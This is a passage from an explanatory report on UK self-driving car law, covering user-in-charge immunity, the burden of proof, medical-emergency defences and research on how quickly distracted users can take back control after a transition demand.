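However, the literal reading would also mean that someone who took over, drove past the roadworks and switched the feature back on had no immunity for the rest of the journey, because every later act would come after an expired transition period. Parliament cannot have intended that, so a court would have to read some limit into section 48(1), most sensibly that it applies only to people who did not take over in time. That would fit the Department for Transport's explanation that the immunity ends so that people answer for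 not taking back control. The Explanatory Notes do not mention the conflict, and ministers or Parliament could remove the doubt with clearer wording.

### Who has to prove what

A person who relies on the immunity must first prove, under section 51(2), that they were the user-in-charge at the relevant time and that section 48(1) does not apply, for example because the transition period had not ended. Under the ordinary rule for defendants, they would have to show that this is more likely than not.

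The burden is lighter for someone who relies on section 48(2), the exception for a car that mishandles a missed demand. They need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the exception then applies unless the prosecution disproves it beyond reasonable doubt. This makes sense because a user can hardly be expected to prove that software breached its authorisation requirements.

The same reasoning seems to apply to the car's demand that the human take over. The best evidence of when the alarm started, and whether the seat vibrated, will usually be in the car's records. Ministers can require an ASDE to share information with public authorities and private businesses such as insurers, but Part 2 of the Act gives a defendant no right to that information. Section 51 also does not specify who must prove that a person drove well enough after a handover.

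### Sudden illness

A user-in-charge may miss a transition demand because they have had a heart attack or a stroke. The insurer AXA UK wanted an explicit exemption for proven health emergencies, and the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders asked for changes to the motorway regulations.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission found that existing law usually excuses a driver who suffers an unforeseeable medical emergency, but that the rules for doing so are complicated and uncertain. The main defence is automatism, which applies when a person's actions are involuntary.

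Courts in England and Wales distinguish between external and internal causes of a loss of control. In *R v Quick* (1973), a diabetic man who had taken insulin without eating could plead automatism, because the insulin was an external cause. In *R v Hennessy* (1989), a diabetic man who had not taken his insulin had to plead insanity, because the cause was the disease itself. Courts have treated epilepsy and sleepwalking as insanity on the same basis. By that logic, a user who had a stroke while their car stopped in a motorway lane might have to plead insanity too.

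A defendant who produces enough evidence of automatism must be acquitted unless the prosecution disproves it. A defendant who pleads insanity must prove it. If they succeed, the result is a special verdict of "not guilty by reason of insanity", and the court can then order supervision or detention in hospital.

Scottish law leaves a wider gap. Automatism there requires an external cause that the accused was not bound to foresee, so a heart attack does not qualify. Someone whose illness had no external cause and was not a mental disorder may have no defence. In practice, Scottish prosecutors often do not follow this distinction. In two cases reported in 2017, *Stewart v Payne* and *McQuade v Clarke*, the court found that they had acted properly in not prosecuting drivers who lost consciousness because of medical conditions.

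Recommendation 49 proposed a specific defence for Scotland. It would cover someone who had to resume driving when a transition demand expired, but a sudden medical condition seriously impaired their ability to do so. The defence would apply only if they had not caused the condition and could not reasonably have anticipated it. The Commissions proposed no equivalent for England and Wales because they wanted reform there to cover all drivers, and the Law Commission of England and Wales planned to return to its earlier work on insanity and automatism. The Scottish Law Commission had no such project.

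Part 2 of the Act does not contain the Scottish defence, and the Explanatory Notes do not give a reason. One objection to the defence is that it would protect a user-in-charge who had a heart attack but not an ordinary Scottish driver with the same illness. Without the defence, a user-in-charge in Scotland must rely on the general law or the prosecutor's discretion. They could cite *Alexander v Dunn*, which affirmed that involuntary actions cannot be the basis for a driving conviction, although that principle is hard to reconcile with the narrow rule on automatism. They might also argue under section 49(2)(b) that an unconscious person did not bring about what the car did. Ministers may be able to use their power under section 50 to fill the gap.

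### The government's questions on transition demands

The Department for Transport sought views on transition demands in a call for evidence that ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026. It asked whether there should be a minimum transition period, as in UN Regulation 157, and how long it should be, but did not propose one. It also asked whether the procedure should vary with the situation or the user, whether all makes of car should follow common standards for alerts, and whether users-in-charge need special training.

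The department described ten seconds as a de facto international benchmark. But the draft UNECE regulation on automated driving systems, which covers more than lane keeping, sets no minimum and leaves manufacturers to justify their own figure. That is close to what the Commissions recommended, and it would allow a longer period for a car whose users are likely to be absorbed in something else. The disadvantage is that someone who changes cars could face a different legal deadline without realising it, because the immunity ends with the transition period. A fixed minimum would guarantee them at least that much time in any car.

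The government had not published a formal response by 28 July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons. TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* reported that the government planned a further consultation in the second half of 2026, once it had drafted the new regulatory framework.

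## Can a person who has stopped watching the road be relied on to take over?

Most people who have looked away from the road can take hold of the controls within a few seconds of an alarm. A minority take much longer, and many start driving before they understand the traffic around them.

Critics of human fallback point out that the less people have to do in running a machine, the harder they find it to step back in. DAC Beachcroft's *Call for Evidence*, the law firm's response to the Department for Transport's questions of December 2025, cites research on this going back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* of 1982. A user-in-charge reading email at 70 miles per hour does not know whether a motorcycle is overtaking or why the traffic ahead is slowing. Someone who rarely drives may also lose skill over the years. For such reasons, some respondents to the Law Commission and Scottish Law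 Commission doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car unless they had much more than ten seconds' notice.

If they are right, the duty to take over is unfair as well as dangerous. The law would invite people to look away and then, when the software reached its limits, hold them responsible for driving they were in no state to do.

### How long people take

Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the alarm (or the appearance of a hazard) to the driver's first action at the controls. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so drivers may have taken far longer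 than they needed.

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), an earlier paper on unhurried takeovers, reviewed 25 studies with similar results. Takeover times averaged 2.96 seconds and ranged from 1.14 to 15 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues report that people are slower to take over control when they are holding a device or doing something that occupies their eyes. They are faster when the situation is urgent, when they have already taken over once in the experiment, and when the alarm uses sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

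Averages are a poor basis for a legal deadline, because the deadline applies to each person. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that individuals could have taken much longer than the averages in the 2019 analysis, and that collisions come from these slower individuals. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) likewise found that most people respond quickly but some take much longer.

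The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports the experiment closest to the British rules. The research agency Lacuna, University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University put 97 people through eight simulated motorway drives each. The car drove itself for two to four minutes while the participant watched a film or played Tetris on a phone, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. A beep and a visual signal then signalled that they should take over, because of roadworks or because a traffic jam had cleared. They had up to 30 seconds and were told to take control as soon as they felt ready and safe.

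The average response time was between about three and five seconds for every activity. The slowest response, by someone reading a magazine, took 24.4 seconds. A few people with nothing to put down took as long as 15 seconds. Nobody had told the participants about the ten-second minimum in the UN rules, and some of the slow ones were tidying up carefully, even putting the lid back on a pen. The experiment therefore cannot show how many people would miss a ten-second deadline they knew about.

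Kinnear, Stuttard and colleagues (2020) reviewed 40 papers for the Department for Transport in *Safe performance of other activities in conditionally automated vehicles* and concluded that there is no single accepted takeover time. The time depends on the traffic, the warning, the activity and the driver, and researchers have used such different simulators and measures that their results are hard to compare.

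### Hands on the wheel and awareness of the road

Drivers can get back into a driving position in less than two seconds, because the movements involved overlap. According to a summary that Kinnear and colleagues quote, drivers typically look up in less than a second, have a foot on the pedal after about 1.5 seconds and touch the steering wheel within 1.5 to 1.8 seconds.

Drivers take longer to regain situational awareness than to start steering. Researchers divide situational awareness into noticing what is nearby, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In a 2017 experiment by Lu and colleagues, which the Department for Transport study describes, people watched videos of traffic on a three-lane road and then tried to reproduce the layout. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to place the vehicles well, and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds. A driver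 could therefore be steering after three seconds without knowing how fast the car in the next lane is approaching.

Drivers can steer poorly just after taking over. The RAC Foundation's *Drivers and conditionally-autonomous cars* (2019) describes a study in which 49 experienced drivers made a 30-minute simulated commute on five consecutive days, bringing their own things to do. On the first day they drifted up to two metres from the centre of the lane, often crossing the markings, and the drift was worst about three seconds after they took over. By the fifth day they stayed in the lane but still wandered by 0.5 to 0.8 metres. DAC Beachcroft cites another experiment, by Merat and colleagues, in which steering remained erratic for up to 40 seconds, enough time for a car at 70 miles per hour to travel about 1.25 kilometres.

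In the Department for Transport experiment, participants mostly looked at the road and the speedometer after the alarm and rarely checked their mirrors. About 17% of those at UCL and 10% of those at Loughborough failed to reach the target speed for the new conditions within 30 seconds. But no particular activity had a significant effect on how well people kept in lane.

Phones were the hardest thing to put down. At UCL, people who had been playing a game on a handheld phone stopped completely before driving in only 12% of cases, and some drove on with the game's music still playing. At Loughborough the figure was 83%. Participants there had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to give them control, whereas those at UCL could just grab the wheel. The Loughborough group had only 24 people and the sites differed in other ways, but the result offers some support for making users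 confirm that they are taking over. The worst phone results also matter less in Britain if the proposed restrictions on phones and screens apply, though the Law Commissions proposed no such restriction on magazines.

### What ten seconds secures

UN Regulation 157 combines its ten-second minimum with other safeguards. If the user does not respond to a transition demand, the car must step up its warnings within four seconds. It also checks every 30 seconds that the user is available, using at least two signs such as hand position, blinking or closed eyes. If the user seems unavailable, the car warns them, and if they do not show that they are available within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

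Under these rules, a car should detect a user who has fallen asleep or left the seat, but the rules do not establish that the user knows what is happening on the road. A car can detect open eyes and a hand on the wheel, neither of which shows that the user has noticed a lane closure or a motorcycle.

The evidence for the ten-second figure is modest. Walch and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in 2017 and thought it seemed adequate, but warned that much depends on the driver and the situation. Zhang and colleagues mention a separate review in which less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver.

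DAC Beachcroft opposes a general ten-second minimum, calling it arbitrary and very likely insufficient. It argues that people could assess the road and take over in ten seconds only if they had already been monitoring the driving to some degree. If so, a rule that depends on a ten-second response would in effect reintroduce the duty to monitor that the Law Commissions had abolished.

Fast responses in a single laboratory session may be partly due to glances at the road that people stop making once they trust the car. Magazine readers in the Department for Transport experiment often glanced at the road, although they had no need to. Kinnear and colleagues report a different simulator study in which people playing a game on a mounted screen took about 4.5 seconds longer to notice a cyclist than people who were not. During the five-day commuting study, the share of visual attention that drivers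 gave to their own activities rose from 70% to 80%.

Giving drivers much longer to take over would not necessarily solve the problem. The commuting study allowed 60 seconds, yet drivers took longer to grasp the wheel on the fifth day than on the first, and some kept writing a message after the alarm. Liang and colleagues found that results improve when the car allows more time than the driver needs, but get worse when the period is unnecessarily long. A very early demand can also look like a false alarm.

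One proposal is for the car to predict how long the individual driver will need to take over and add a margin. DAC Beachcroft also wants the period to vary, with more time for inexperienced users and for heavy vehicles. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the Law Commissions that the period should reflect what users are typically allowed to do, such as eating, texting or watching a film.

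A variable period makes engineering sense but is legally awkward, because the user's immunity ends when the period does. The deadline would change from one demand to the next, so the car would have to indicate how long users had. In the commuting study, however, drivers who could see a countdown tended to spend more of the time carrying on with what they were doing.

### Receptive, but not monitoring

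The Law Commissions' answer to the criticism was to ask users only to be receptive to a transition demand, and never to monitor.

Psychological evidence supports not requiring the user to monitor the road. In a 2015 experiment described in the Department for Transport study, 27% of people supervising an automated car showed signs of drowsiness, compared with 6% of those who watched videos or read. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission also cited a warning about systems that fail often enough to be dangerous but too rarely to keep a supervisor alert. A law requiring idle users to keep watching would probably leave drowsy people monitoring the road badly.

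The Commissions applied this reasoning strictly, even to a burst tyre. SAE expects the user of a Level 3 system to feel the car handling badly, turn on the hazard lights and pull over. The Commissions thought this unrealistic. Incidents involving tyre blow-outs killed 612 people in the United States in 2019, and even attentive drivers tend to panic and brake hard, which is the wrong response. Someone interrupted while watching a film would be even more likely to do so. The Commissions thought the car could deal with a burst tyre better than the user could.

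Other countries expected more of the user, at least when the joint report appeared in January 2022:

- German law required drivers to remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. When the upper house of parliament considered the duty to take over in "obvious circumstances", the examples included important road signs and bad weather.
- French law required users to obey an officer's order to stop, as well as to make way for emergency vehicles.
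- Australia's National Transport Commission had recommended that users stay vigilant for mechanical failures and emergency vehicles, and take over "without undue delay".

The Commissions' argument works well against the German rule. A person absorbed in email will probably miss a road sign, and will not know that the car has missed it too. The Australian wording is less strict, but a user could not easily tell how much delay would be "undue", which matters if the penalty is a criminal conviction.

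The argument is weaker for sirens. Hearing a siren is much like hearing a telephone ring, which SAE uses to explain receptivity. The Commissions' points about deaf users and blaming people for the limits of the software are better reasons for excluding sirens. Most consultees agreed that users should not have to respond to anything except a transition demand, and some added that the car is better able to handle an emergency than a distracted person.

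Receptivity answers only part of the criticism. An alarm alerts users that they must drive, but they still have to work out what is happening on the road, and the Commissions left the regulator to judge how much time that takes.

### The case for human fallback

Many consultees who accepted a duty to answer transition demands argued that companies were already designing cars that work this way and that the law needed to accommodate them. A car that hands over at the end of a motorway can be useful long before engineers can build one that drives everywhere. A user who responds also keeps the car from stopping in the path of other motorists.

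The duty has support even among people who worry about safety. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation, responding to the Department for Transport's call for evidence, wanted users to be free of liability for how the car drives itself unless they fail to respond to a transition demand. DAC Beachcroft agrees that a self-driving car can require its user to answer a "clear and timely" demand, but objects to the ten seconds.

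Some of the evidence is also encouraging. People take about a second longer to respond to their first demand to take over than to their next, according to Kinnear and colleagues. In the commuting study, drivers took over best on the fourth day, when sudden fog forced an unplanned takeover. The researchers inferred that drivers do not do their best when they see no need to.

Training may also help. In a small pilot study, people who learned a simple takeover procedure checked their mirrors more often and were more likely to notice a hazard than people who had only the user manual. DAC Beachcroft proposes making training compulsory. Each new user would be trained on the car's own screen, with checks that they were paying attention, and could not use self-driving until they had finished.

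None of these findings deals with the loss of driving skill over years. When Kinnear and colleagues wrote their review, no study of this kind of automation had followed drivers for more than five days.

### Should the car have to leave the traffic by itself?

If some users will always respond late or not at all, safety depends on what the car does next. A substantial minority of consultees wanted a car to count as self-driving only if it could leave the traffic by itself. A user's failure to respond would then usually cause inconvenience rather than a hazard.

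The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission refused to make this an absolute rule. Some motorways use every lane for traffic, so a car may have no hard shoulder to reach, and under the rule software would have to meet a higher standard than a human driver. The rule could also delay self-driving cars and their benefits. Even the best system sometimes fails, and it may then be unable to drive itself to safety.

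The first reason rules out a requirement that applies everywhere, but it does not justify letting a car stop in a live lane beside an empty hard shoulder. Similarly, the point about failed systems does not cover a car that issues a demand because its motorway exit is approaching. A car that has lost its sensors may have to stop where it is, but this one still works, and the law could reasonably require it to find somewhere safer to stop.

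The remaining drawback is delay, which is real, though the Commissions gave no estimate of it. The risk to be weighed against it depends on how often people miss demands. If 100,000 cars each issued two demands a day, users missed one in 500, and every missed demand ended with a stop in lane, there would be 400 such stops a day. These figures are only assumptions, but they show how a small failure rate could regularly create danger on busy roads.

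Requiring SAE Level 4 would not have guaranteed that a car could reach safety without help, because SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition includes stopping in the car's current path. The Commissions instead left regulators free to require more than a stop in lane, and suggested that road operators could reduce the danger by closing the lane immediately.

Regulators have good reason to use that freedom from the start. In *Regulating the future*, Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) argue that the government should begin with strict safety rules and review them as evidence from real roads accumulates, because tightening them only after accidents would damage public confidence. For missed demands, this would mean requiring a working car to leave the traffic wherever the road allows, and relaxing that rule only if users prove more reliable than the simulator studies suggest.
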